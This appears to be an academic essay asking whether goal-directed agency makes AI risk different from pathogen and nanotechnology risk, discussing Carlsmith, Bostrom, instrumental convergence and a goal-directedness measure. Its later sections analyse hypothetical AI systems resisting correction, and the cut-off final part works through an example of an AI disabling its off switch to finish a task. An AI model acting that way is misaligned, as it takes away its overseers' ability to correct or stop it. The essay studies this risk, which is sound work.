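# Goal-directed agency as the difference between AI risk and the risks of biotechnology and nanotechnology

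## The objection that the argument proves too much, and the reply from goals

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects). One objection is that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning seems to show that biotechnology and nanotechnology also threaten such a catastrophe. Defenders commonly reply that AI is a special case because a virus has no goals, whereas an advanced AI system might have some and might work against the people who try to contain or correct it. The strength of that reply depends on what it takes to have a goal, what having one would lead a machine to do, and whether a virus can in effect have the goals of whoever releases it.

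The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, counts an event as an existential disaster if it would extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose all control over their affairs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term for extinction because current discussion is mostly about extinction. The wider definition is better for comparing technologies, because several of the outcomes that worry writers on AI would leave people alive but powerless, and excluding those outcomes by definition would settle part of the question in advance.

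An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other agent of disease whose properties people have deliberately altered. Bostrom's example is a virus that spreads and mutates as easily as influenza and is as lethal as HIV. A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, not yet built, that would make things molecule by molecule and might make copies of itself. "Grey goo" is the usual nickname for assemblers that escape control and keep copying themselves. Nanotechnology is a much wider field, and the 2008 chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* says most nanoscale technologies pose no significant danger of global catastrophe. It identifies molecular manufacturing as the branch that may pose "several risks of global scope and high probability".

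Containment means keeping a hazard within set limits, for example by sealing a virus in a laboratory or running a program on a computer with no network connection. Correction means changing, repairing or shutting down a system after someone has found a fault in it, for example by patching software or switching off the machine. Correction hardly applies to a virus already at large, because nobody can recall it and repair it. People can only change its surroundings, with vaccines, drugs and quarantine.

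### The short argument and its substitutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gives a very short form of the argument in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008): "A sufficiently powerful AI could overwhelm any human resistance and wipe out humanity", and therefore people should not build AI. He offers it as a specimen of bad reasoning. With the forecast that it takes for granted put in, and with a milder conclusion, it runs like this:

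> A sufficiently powerful AI could destroy humanity. If research continues, people will one day build a sufficiently powerful AI. So AI research puts humanity in danger of destruction.

The critic now changes the subject of each sentence and leaves the rest alone:

> Sufficiently powerful biotechnology could produce a pathogen that destroys humanity. If research continues, people will one day have such biotechnology. So biotechnology research puts humanity in danger of destruction.

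> Sufficiently powerful nanotechnology could produce self-copying assemblers that destroy humanity. If research continues, people will one day have sufficiently powerful nanotechnology. So nanotechnology research puts humanity in danger of destruction.

The substitution works so easily because the word "sufficiently" sets no specific level of power. In the opening sentence, it means whatever level would be enough to destroy humanity, so the sentence is true of almost anything, including a sufficiently large rock from space. The only substantive claim is the forecast about where research will lead, and the short form includes no evidence for that forecast in any of the three cases.

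### When "proves too much" is a refutation

The best-known use of this kind of objection dates from the eleventh century. Anselm of Canterbury had argued that God, as the greatest thing anyone can conceive, must exist, because a thing that exists is greater than one that does not. The monk Gaunilo answered that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. Since there is no such island, at least one of Anselm's steps had to be wrong, and Gaunilo could show this without saying which.

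The objection that an argument proves too much works only if the parallel argument has the same form as the original, has premises at least as well supported, and reaches a conclusion that is false or that the original's defender cannot accept. Gaunilo's argument about the island easily meets these conditions. A parallel argument about engineered pathogens does not obviously meet them, because it is plausible that biotechnology endangers humanity. Bostrom holds that the most severe existential risks of this century come from technologies not yet developed, and he names designed viruses, weapons made by molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines. If a critic objects that his reasoning about AI would also count against biotechnology, he can reply that he already considers biotechnology a risk.

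His agreement does not make the extra conclusion true. The estimates that Bostrom collects are personal judgements of the combined risk from all causes of ruin. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than even. Bostrom remarks that people who think the threats are severe are probably more likely to write books about them. Still, the critic's objection depends on the extra conclusion being false, and a few alarmed specialists are enough to show that the critic cannot take that for granted.

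The strength of the objection also depends a good deal on what the original argument concluded. If it concluded only that AI *could* cause an existential catastrophe, the parallel claim about biotechnology is easy to accept. If it concluded that AI probably *will*, far fewer people would accept the parallel forecast. If it concluded that people should not build AI at all, as in Yudkowsky's example, the parallel is a ban on biotechnology, including the research that Bostrom expects to produce better diagnostics, vaccines and antiviral drugs. Hardly anyone will accept that. The objection is therefore weak against a modest claim of risk and quite strong against a demand that people not build AI, and people who argue over it often have different conclusions in mind.

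In response, a defender can accept the extra conclusion, give up the argument, or name a relevant difference between AI and the other technologies.

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts the objection outright. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task.) He centres his argument on a "recipe for ruin", a technology cheap and easy to make that could end humanity or kill more than nine people in ten. He says nobody yet knows of one, but he offers candidates such as an engineered virus or mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from the mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nielsen imagines a sceptic who complains that the worry is then about scientific ingenuity in general and hardly about ASI. "This is correct", he replies. On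 his account, ASI adds to the danger because it could uncover such recipes much sooner and put them within reach of people who now lack the expertise.

On this view, one can argue for worrying about AI without making any claim about goals. Nielsen does not deny that an AI system might escape control. But he thinks that whether it will is not the fundamental question, and that treating it as fundamental is a mistake, because work that makes AI easier to control also makes it easier to sell and so hastens the dangerous capabilities. If he is right, AI no longer counts as a separate hazard, and differs from the others only in degree, by bringing them on faster.

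Yudkowsky concedes that the short argument fails, and calls its mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will contain any, because nobody has shown that the machine would want to bake them. The reasoning jumps from what a system can do to what it will do. He pairs the pessimistic version with an optimistic one, in which a sufficiently powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives, and therefore people should build AI. The same form of argument supports both building AI and not building it, so it proves too much even without the comparison to biotechnology.

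Yudkowsky puts the missing premise in brackets: "And the AI would decide to do so." With this premise included, the argument no longer transfers easily to biotechnology, because pathogens don't decide anything. Biotechnology could still cause a catastrophe, since a pathogen released by malice or by accident only has to spread. The two hazards would therefore lead to catastrophe in different ways, which gives the argument's defender a candidate for the relevant difference. The premise doesn't establish which hazard is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

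### The reply from goals

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) develops that candidate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He begins with ordinary disasters such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage may be terrible but "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but "it isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up", and it isn't trying to spread. A highly capable AI system that sought power, and whose objectives conflicted with those of the people around it, would be trying to undermine their efforts to stop it.

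Contamination is an easy case for this contrast. Viruses, unlike radioactive dust, copy themselves, and evolution has shaped many of them to get past their hosts' defences. Carlsmith says in a footnote that harmful structures optimised for copying themselves, such as pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo", are a closer analogy, but that they too "lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence". This footnote matters more for answering the objection than the passage it is attached to, because people who say the argument proves too much have pathogens and assemblers in mind, not fallout. However, the footnote is only one sentence long and asserts the difference without arguing for it.

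The rest of his report makes clear what he means by the relevant type. He is concerned with systems capable of *agentic planning*, his term for making and carrying out plans, based on a model of the world, in pursuit of objectives. He adds *strategic awareness*, which requires the model to be good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and could use the answer in its plans. Nobody supposes that a virus can do this, though it is harder to say exactly what counts as having a goal than the footnote suggests.

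Carlsmith distinguishes systems that seek power from those that do not, whether they are computational or biological. He says that his caution about creating agents much more intelligent than people would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, human or not. AI systems that do not seek power may still do a lot of harm, he allows, but the power they already have limits that harm, and they will not try to keep that power when people step in. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it became existential.

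The reply from goals therefore defends only some worries about AI. Swoboda and colleagues divide the scenarios for extinction into two pathways. In the first, accidents or malicious users cause the harm, and the leading example is someone who uses AI to design or make a biological weapon. In the second, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The reply applies only to the second pathway, because when a person uses AI to make a pathogen, the danger from AI and the danger from biotechnology are the same.

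Carlsmith's full argument also differs in structure from the short one. He holds that by 2070 people will be able to build capable systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness, and will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do seek it but look attractive to deploy anyway. In the remaining steps, some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, this continues until more or less everyone is permanently disempowered, and that outcome is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent, a figure he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. One may doubt any of these steps, which is a strength of the argument, since none is true merely because of the word "sufficiently".

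If the argument is applied to an engineered pathogen instead of an AI system, the steps about seeking power fail. The step about incentives also fails, at least for commercial incentives, because a firm may have excellent reasons to distribute a capable AI system as widely as possible but has none to distribute a lethal virus. A defender of the argument can therefore point to incentives as well as goals as a difference between the two. But incentives explain only how a dangerous system would become widespread. The reply from goals is meant to explain why people could not get rid of it after seeing the damage.

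The idea predates Carlsmith's report. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky writes that AI "does not belong to the same graph" as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy. "Sufficiently tall skyscrapers", he adds, "do not potentially start doing their own engineering." In that passage he bases the distinction on intelligence, which let people invent armoured tanks while lions had only claws. Some pages later he considers an AI system that has surpassed its programmers but has faulty goals. Such a system, he writes, "may actively resist our attempts to correct it", and would probably win if it were smarter than a human. Intelligence and goals are separate reasons for treating AI differently. A highly intelligent system that was indifferent to being corrected would be unlike any skyscraper, but its makers could still switch it off.

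Not every claimed difference between AI and other technologies answers the objection. Swoboda and colleagues argue against treating AI risk as merely a subclass of technological risk, because this ignores "profound differences between AI and most other technologies". The difference they name is that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent AI. That may be true, but a sufficiently contagious and lethal virus would not allow a second attempt either, so this difference alone does not prevent someone from making the same argument about biotechnology.

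### The reply in five premises

Set out in full, the reply from goals has five premises:

1. Pathogens and molecular assemblers have no goals in the relevant sense.
2. Advanced AI systems will have goals in that sense.
3. Such goals tend to produce resistance to correction.
4. Resistance makes a hazard much harder to contain.
5. Nothing else gives biotechnology or nanotechnology the same feature.

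If all five claims are true, an argument for AI risk that rests on goals does not apply to biotechnology or nanotechnology, so the objection fails against it. This would not establish which technology is most likely to cause a catastrophe, and a hazard without goals may still arrive first.

The first two premises must use "goal" in the same sense. In a loose sense, a virus has the goal of reproducing, and the first premise is false. In a very strict sense, a goal might require conscious desire, and then it is unclear whether the second premise is true. The reply needs an intermediate sense that applies to the machine but not to the virus, and a reason other than convenience for choosing it. The second premise is also a forecast. Critics argue that it assumes the difference it should establish, because they see present AI systems as tools that serve their users' purposes and have no objectives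 of their own.

The third premise rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The premise describes a tendency, so the behaviour of a single system, whether docile or disobedient, would not refute it or go far towards proving it. The fourth premise is a comparison with biotechnology and nanotechnology, and it sets a high standard because their hazards are already very hard to contain, even though they do not resist anyone.

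The fifth claim is the most vulnerable because it is a sweeping negative, which a single counterexample would refute. The obvious candidate is a person who wants a virus to spread. Unlike the virus, that person can notice a quarantine and plan a way around it.

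## Why pathogens and molecular assemblers do not count as agents

People often describe viruses as if they had purposes, saying that a virus evades the immune system, learns to infect a new host or fights back against a drug. If these descriptions were literally true, the first premise of the reply from goals would be false, and the reply would fail regardless of what AI systems are like. Whether they are literally true depends on how a pathogen becomes able to get past a defence.

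### Adaptation without a plan

A virus particle is genetic material inside a protein coat. It cannot steer, so it drifts in air or fluid until it meets a cell that its coat fits. If it gets inside, the cell's machinery copies it. Some copies contain errors, called mutations. Most mutations harm the virus or make no difference, but occasionally one helps the particles enter cells or pass from person to person, and particles with that mutation leave more descendants. The population changes over many rounds of copying, although no particle acts to improve its situation.

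Epidemiologists describe the spread of an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Suppose this number is 3 when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If precautions prevent a fraction *p* of infections, each case infects 3 × (1 − *p*) people. The outbreak shrinks when that figure is below 1, which requires *p* to exceed 2/3, or about 67 per cent. A health service that prevents 70 per cent of infections therefore shrinks the outbreak, since each case infects only 0.9 others.

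Now a mutation produces a variant that would infect 4.5 people per case without precautions. The threshold rises to 1 − 1/4.5, or about 78 per cent, and 70 per cent is no longer enough, because each case of the variant infects 1.35 others. If there are 1,000 cases of the old strain and one of the variant at first, the total falls for fourteen rounds of infection, to just under 300, and then rises. After seventeen rounds the variant is about as common as the old strain, and after that it makes up most cases. Officials who see only the totals may think the virus has found a way round their measures.

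The variant spreads one and a half times as fast as the old strain whether people take no precautions (4.5 against 3) or do take them (1.35 against 0.9), so it would have replaced the old strain even if the officials had done nothing.

Escape from a vaccine looks more like resistance, because the vaccine itself gives the new variant its advantage. Suppose a mutation lets the virus infect vaccinated people but makes it spread slightly less well in general, so that each case infects 2.7 people instead of 3. Before the vaccine, the mutant shrinks by a tenth relative to the old strain in every round of infection. The vaccine then cuts the old strain to 0.9 infections per case and does nothing to the mutant, which now triples relative to the old strain in every round. A planner that foresaw the vaccine would have accepted the small loss and kept a stock of the mutant in reserve. Selection cannot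 do this, because it favours whatever spreads best under present conditions, and before the vaccine the escape mutation was a handicap.

The mutation may exist by chance before the vaccine does. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück demonstrated this kind of chance mutation in 1943 with bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew many small cultures separately and then exposed each one to the virus. If contact with the virus had caused resistance, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a handful had many. In those cultures with many survivors, a mutation had occurred generations before the virus arrived, and the mutant had had time to multiply.

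Doctors take advantage of pathogens' lack of foresight when they treat HIV or tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If resistance to each of two drugs arises independently in one copy in a million, resistance to both arises in one copy in a trillion. Giving the drugs one after the other would let the population evolve resistance to the first and multiply before it was exposed to the second. An agent that knew the treatment plan would prepare for both drugs before the first dose.

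Some living things do seem to anticipate. Many trees drop their leaves as the days shorten, weeks before the first hard frost. They do this without foreseeing the winter, because over thousands of winters the ancestors that responded to short days survived more often. If people used the same measure against a pathogen for long enough, and the measure always had some early sign, selection could favour a response to that sign. A lineage can therefore prepare for a measure only if its ancestors met something like it. Whatever people do in an emergency that threatens the human species is likely to be new, so a pathogen would probably not be prepared for it.

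Pathogens can be dangerous even though they have no foresight. A large population of viruses produces an enormous number of variants at once, and one of them may defeat a vaccine that its designers thought secure. The first premise concerns how a hazard gets past human defences, so it can be true even if the hazard does so often.

### Self-copying machines

Molecular assemblers are harder to examine because nobody has built one. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea, gave the original warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which Freitas (2000) quotes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. Drexler feared that artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", and that such machines might be "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". He compared them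 to pests, noting that people already have trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies. The danger he described came from the machines' physical properties, and he did not suppose that they would want anything.

"Global ecophagy" is Freitas's term for the conversion of all living matter on Earth into copies of a machine. He first assumed unlimited food and no obstacles to growth. Under those conditions, a replicator of about 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds would use up the carbon in the living world in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. He then considered the obstacles to such growth.

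Replicators that drifted on the wind at about ten metres a second would take roughly a month to cover the globe from a single starting point, although many starting points would shorten this greatly. The designs Freitas considered contain much more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Living things also grow back, so a slow replicator would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all biomass each year to exceed regrowth.

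Heat is the most restrictive limit. Taking molecules apart and building new ones releases energy, which Freitas put at about 100 megajoules per kilogram of machine. If too many replicators worked at once, their waste heat would eventually burn or boil the matter they feed on. Replicators that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around twenty months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would produce more heat, so people would notice them sooner. Freitas concluded that in every scenario he examined, vigilant monitoring could detect the machines early enough for people to deploy a defence.

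These figures are less reassuring than they look. The twenty-month estimate assumes the 100-megajoule figure, and Freitas reports a theoretical claim by Drexler that this figure could be a thousand times lower. Heat would then hardly slow the machines down, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Early detection also helps only if someone is watching and has a defence ready. Freitas recommended permanent infrared surveillance by satellite and a long research programme to provide both. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book that Freitas wrote with Ralph Merkle, repeats that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

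Nothing in Freitas's analysis gives replicators a means of trying to avoid detection, although he describes slow, cool growth as the best strategy for a population "attempting to evade premature detection". The machines would copy themselves at whatever rate their construction and surroundings allowed, with or without satellites overhead. If that rate were too low for the satellites to detect, the reason would be chance or a designer's foresight. Freitas's calculations do not require a machine that slows down *because* it knows about the satellites, which would be a different sort of hazard.

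An assembler may be even less adaptable than a virus. Adapting by mutation requires copying errors that the copies can survive, and a machine that checked each copy against a fixed blueprint might produce hardly any. Freitas thought replicators able to live off the natural world were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. He thought they would require a long, purposeful effort or deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps with methods that imitate evolution. Such experiments might produce machines that vary and undergo selection, but these would adapt only as a viral lineage does and would be just as unable to prepare for something new.

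Drexler later gave up the grey goo scenario as a practical concern. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that useful manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for general readers, Drexler (2004) calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and explains that systems that do not copy themselves can make products more simply and efficiently. Such a system would be a desktop factory with very small parts that, like a printer, cannot move around on its own. There is therefore no incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

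He also concedes that no physical law forbids runaway replication. His argument depends on what manufacturers have reason to build, so it does not cover someone who wants a destructive machine. He says the chief danger lies in what people choose to do with powerful technologies, which is a separate difficulty for the reply because the goals then belong to the machines' owners rather than the machines.

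### A feared hazard that would not need to adapt

A virus gets past a vaccine by changing, but mirror bacteria, if anyone ever made them, might get past immune systems without changing. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and natural life uses only one form of each. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that natural DNA and RNA are right-handed and natural proteins are left-handed, and that a mirror organism would have the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the natural form, so they might have little effect on the mirror form.

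An international group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop held after the warning, summarises the group's concern that the bacteria could evade immune systems and then cause disease in people, other animals and plants. Slides on the group's recommendations, also hosted by the National Academies, describe countermeasures as feasible but "likely insufficient to prevent widespread harm". The group recommended that, given current understanding, nobody create mirror bacteria, but that research on individual mirror molecules for medicines continue.

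Several of these scientists had a professional interest in the opposite conclusion, because they had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports this and adds that the scientists do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. Signatories writing in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* say that they rarely call for a ban on research and do not do so lightly, and that compelling evidence could change their minds.

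Still, the hazard is hypothetical. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write cautiously that "some scientists warn" that mirror bacteria "could" pose an unprecedented threat because they "might" evade immune systems. According to IFLScience's *Synthetically Made Mirror Bacteria Could Pose a Huge Risk to Multicellular Life*, the scientists behind the technical report thought making a mirror bacterium could take more than a decade.

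According to the technical report, as quoted by IFLScience, mirror bacteria "would behave identically" to ordinary ones "in isolation". For instance, they would grow at the same rate on nutrients that have no handedness. They would be dangerous because their molecules fit poorly with those of everything around them. A mirror bacterium would evade an antibody without having any goal, much as a left-handed screw evades a right-handed nut. The danger would exist from the first cell, before any mutation or selection.

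If the warning is right, a hazard with no goals could be nearly the worst there is. RAND treats the creation of mirror life by anyone as a possible global catastrophe and concentrates on preventing it, which is sensible if containment would probably fail. A defender of the reply from goals can accept all this but must deny that the bacteria would act against the people fighting them. If chemists found a drug that worked, the bacteria would do nothing to hinder its manufacture or keep it out of hospitals, although a resistant mutant might appear later.

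### What counts as planning

So far the argument has relied on an informal contrast between adapting and planning, but the word "goal" is too loose to support it. Many species of bacteria can swim, and they steer by comparing the current concentration of some food with the concentration a few seconds ago. They tend to keep going if it is rising and to turn if it is falling. It is natural to say that such a bacterium is trying to reach the food. Forest fires spread to whatever will burn, jump gaps and flare up again after firefighters leave. The researcher Katja Grace often uses fires as counterexamples to definitions of agency, because a fire brings about one type of outcome fairly robustly and so meets many of those definitions.

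Carlsmith tries to exclude such cases by asking about planning. People will say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, he notes, but they are less tempted to say that it is *planning* to. His examples of planning are a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. To count as an agentic planner, a system must choose its actions using a model of their outcomes, as that person does, or do something close enough to justify the same predictions about its behaviour.

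Carlsmith's account is broad. A system's objectives do not have to be simple, constant or long-term, and no formula for them has to exist inside it. The system need not plan all the time or have a body, and one that only answers questions can qualify. However, it must use its plans to select its own actions, a restriction that matters for language models. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request but does nothing with it is not planning in Carlsmith's sense.

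He says that thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill, forest fires and robots that twitch at random all fail the test. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, passes, as do its relatives AlphaGo and MuZero, because each considers future moves and picks among them according to where they lead. He thinks various self-driving cars probably pass. He leaves AlphaStar open, which plays the video game StarCraft with complex long-range strategies, because it is unclear whether the program represents the long-term consequences of its moves or has merely acquired very good habits. Language models like GPT-3, which predict text, are also unclear cases. They might do something like planning while producing text, but the text need not reveal whether they do.

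That last judgement dates from 2021. Developers have since built agents by connecting language models to software that carries out their instructions. These systems may use their plans to choose what to do next, so they can't be ruled out as agents on the grounds that they only write plans. It can still be hard to tell whether they choose steps for their expected results or repeat patterns of steps from their training data.

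Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself, just as no single neuron in a human brain plans a trip. The mindlessness of each viral particle therefore does not rule out that a viral lineage has goals. To count as a planner, the lineage as a whole would have to represent what would follow from different courses of action and choose among them on that basis. A genome does contain traces of the conditions under which earlier generations succeeded, and one could call that a kind of model. But nothing uses those traces to compare possible mutations before they occur. Variants have to exist, and spread or die out, before selection can distinguish between them.

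Planning alone is not enough for the reply. AlphaGo plans, but nobody worries that it will interfere with the staff who maintain its computers, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith therefore also requires strategic awareness, which needs a model that includes power over people. He thinks self-driving cars fall short of this too, since they have little more than a map and short-range predictions about traffic. Both strategic awareness and planning come in degrees. Carlsmith admits that lines between instinct, habit and planning "can get blurry fast", and he lists confusion about these concepts among the most likely ways for arguments of this kind to mislead.

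He says that he wants to pick out the type of thinking for which arguments about the usefulness of power are relevant to what a system does. This is a better reason for his lines than the one a critic may suspect, which is that he drew them to include AI and exclude viruses. An argument that staying in operation would help a system achieve its objectives can influence its behaviour only if something in the system represents its objectives, the threat to its operation and the connection between them. Mutating before next winter's vaccine would "help" this winter's influenza, in the sense that more copies would survive, but even a sound argument to that effect has no influence on the virus, because nothing in it represents these things.

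### A measure based on behaviour

Carlsmith's standard refers to what goes on inside a system, which outsiders often cannot see. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on behaviour, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. MEG quantifies how much attributing goals improves the prediction.

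One begins with a guess about the goal, in the form of a utility function that gives a score to each outcome. A system might pursue that goal well or badly, so for every level of success that is possible, one works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids slipping in assumptions beyond the goal itself.) Each of these behaviours serves as a prediction. One finds the prediction that best fits what the system really does and compares it with blind guessing:

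> MEG(π) = max over *m* of E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

π is the system's behaviour, *s* is what it observes, *d* is the option it takes and *n* is the number of options. *m* is any of the predictions just described, and *m*(*d* | *s*) is the probability of the option taken under that prediction. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the situations and choices that the behaviour produces. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

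MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Reaching the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1. With only two options, the predicted probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese is always *e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *e*<sup>−β</sup>), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. This probability is 50 per cent at β = 0 and 90 per cent at β = ln 3, and it approaches 100 per cent as β grows without limit.

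A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, because a guess about its goal predicts its choices no better than chance. If a mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 90 per cent. The average log probability is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Blind guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693, so the mouse scores the difference, about 0.37 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes the other way scores the same, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. The maximum rises with the number of choices, so ten such choices could yield up to 6.9 nats.

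The measure has some desirable properties. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, and doubling all the utilities does not change the score. In small grid experiments where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made the agent's moves more random. The score also fell as they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even when the agent made the best possible moves. That makes sense, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence that anything was aiming at it.

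But MEG cannot support the reply from goals, because it gives a thermostat the same score as the perfect mouse. A thermostat that switches the heating on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is too warm has two options and always takes the better one, so it scores 0.69 nats per decision.

A viral lineage can do as well, if we treat the whole population in the vaccine example as the system. It "observes" whether people are using the vaccine. Its "decision" is which of the two strains is common after fifty rounds of infection, and its supposed goal is to infect as many people per case as possible. Without the vaccine, the old strain becomes common, and it infects 3 people per case compared with the mutant's 2.7. With the vaccine, the mutant becomes common, and it still infects 2.7 compared with the old strain's 0.9. The lineage takes the better option every time and scores the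 full 0.69. Someone who knew nothing about mutation could predict the outcome correctly by supposing that the virus wanted to spread.

MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as capturing the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and they do not claim that it detects planning. The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any system that behaves in a fixed way can score as perfectly goal-directed when measured against its own actions, so they say that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If the investigator overlooks what a system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations studied, and a supposed goal that predicts behaviour well there may predict it poorly elsewhere.

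They suggest that observing a system after deliberately changing its surroundings might separate true goals from spurious ones. A thermostat quickly fails this test. If the heater is rewired so that "on" cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. A viral lineage does better, since it will often adapt to new conditions, given enough generations and a suitable mutation. A test that changes only future events is more discriminating. Scheduling a vaccination campaign for next year does not change this year's viral population. But if a system with planning and strategic awareness learns that it will be shut down tomorrow, it can take this into account and act differently today. Whether it does depends on its objectives.

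### The criterion applied

The table lists a weak test, whether something reliably produces some result, alongside the two conditions that Carlsmith combines. The entries for assemblers apply to the kind of machine that Drexler warned about and Freitas analysed, which would follow fixed instructions.

| System | Reliably brings about some result | Selects actions by a model of their effects | Plans with a model that includes the people in charge |
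|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Virus particle | Only on contact with a suitable cell | No | No |
| Evolving viral lineage | Yes, over many generations | No | No |
| Molecular assembler | Yes, if it worked as proposed | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent | Often | Unclear, and varies between systems | Possible; a question for experiments |

The viral lineage and the thermostat both have goals under the weak test, so a defender who relies on that test has to give up the first premise. A test that requires planning excludes both, but it includes the chess engine, which can foresee a checkmate many moves away but has no representation of a person who could turn it off. Only the test in the last column separates hazards that could take account of a particular attempt to stop them from hazards that could not, so the reply has to use "goal" in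 that sense.

The first premise is then true of pathogens and of assemblers as people have so far imagined them, but the second premise becomes stricter. To satisfy it, advanced AI systems must plan with a model that includes their operators and what those operators might do. Being capable, or pursuing assigned tasks with great persistence, is not enough. An assembler could in principle meet the same condition if someone gave it or its swarm a controlling program that planned in this way. It would then be an AI system itself, and the comparison would no longer be between AI and a different technology.

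## How having a goal could lead a system to resist correction

The third premise of the reply from goals is that most goals would give a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown, if the system can foresee it. The usual argument for this premise is instrumental convergence.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He wrote that some things raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which makes many intelligent agents likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website,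 compares such things to petrol, which almost all drivers have to stop for at some point, wherever they are going.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On this account, a coffee-fetching machine would keep itself running even if nobody had built in a wish to survive, because it has to be running to fetch the coffee. It would have no reason to keep itself running once the coffee had arrived. Words like "want" and "prefer" need not imply feelings here. Thornley says readers who object to them can suppose the machine acts as if it wanted something.

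*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, repeats the claim in a strong form, saying that continuing to operate is useful "for almost any objective". Even if that is true, continuing to operate might be only slightly useful, and the system might have other objectives that give it reason to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task. It assigns a value of 1 to a finished task and 0 to an unfinished one. There is a 0.3 chance that its operators will shut it down before it finishes. It can disable its off switch, but the time and effort this takes would reduce the value it gets by 0.05.

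> Leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
>
> Disable the switch: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The system disables the switch, although its goal does not mention survival. Now suppose that it also puts a cost on defying its operators. If that cost is 0.30, disabling the switch is worth only 0.65, and the system leaves it alone. Any cost above 0.25 has the same effect. In general, the system disables the switch when

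> *p* × *V* > *c* + *d*

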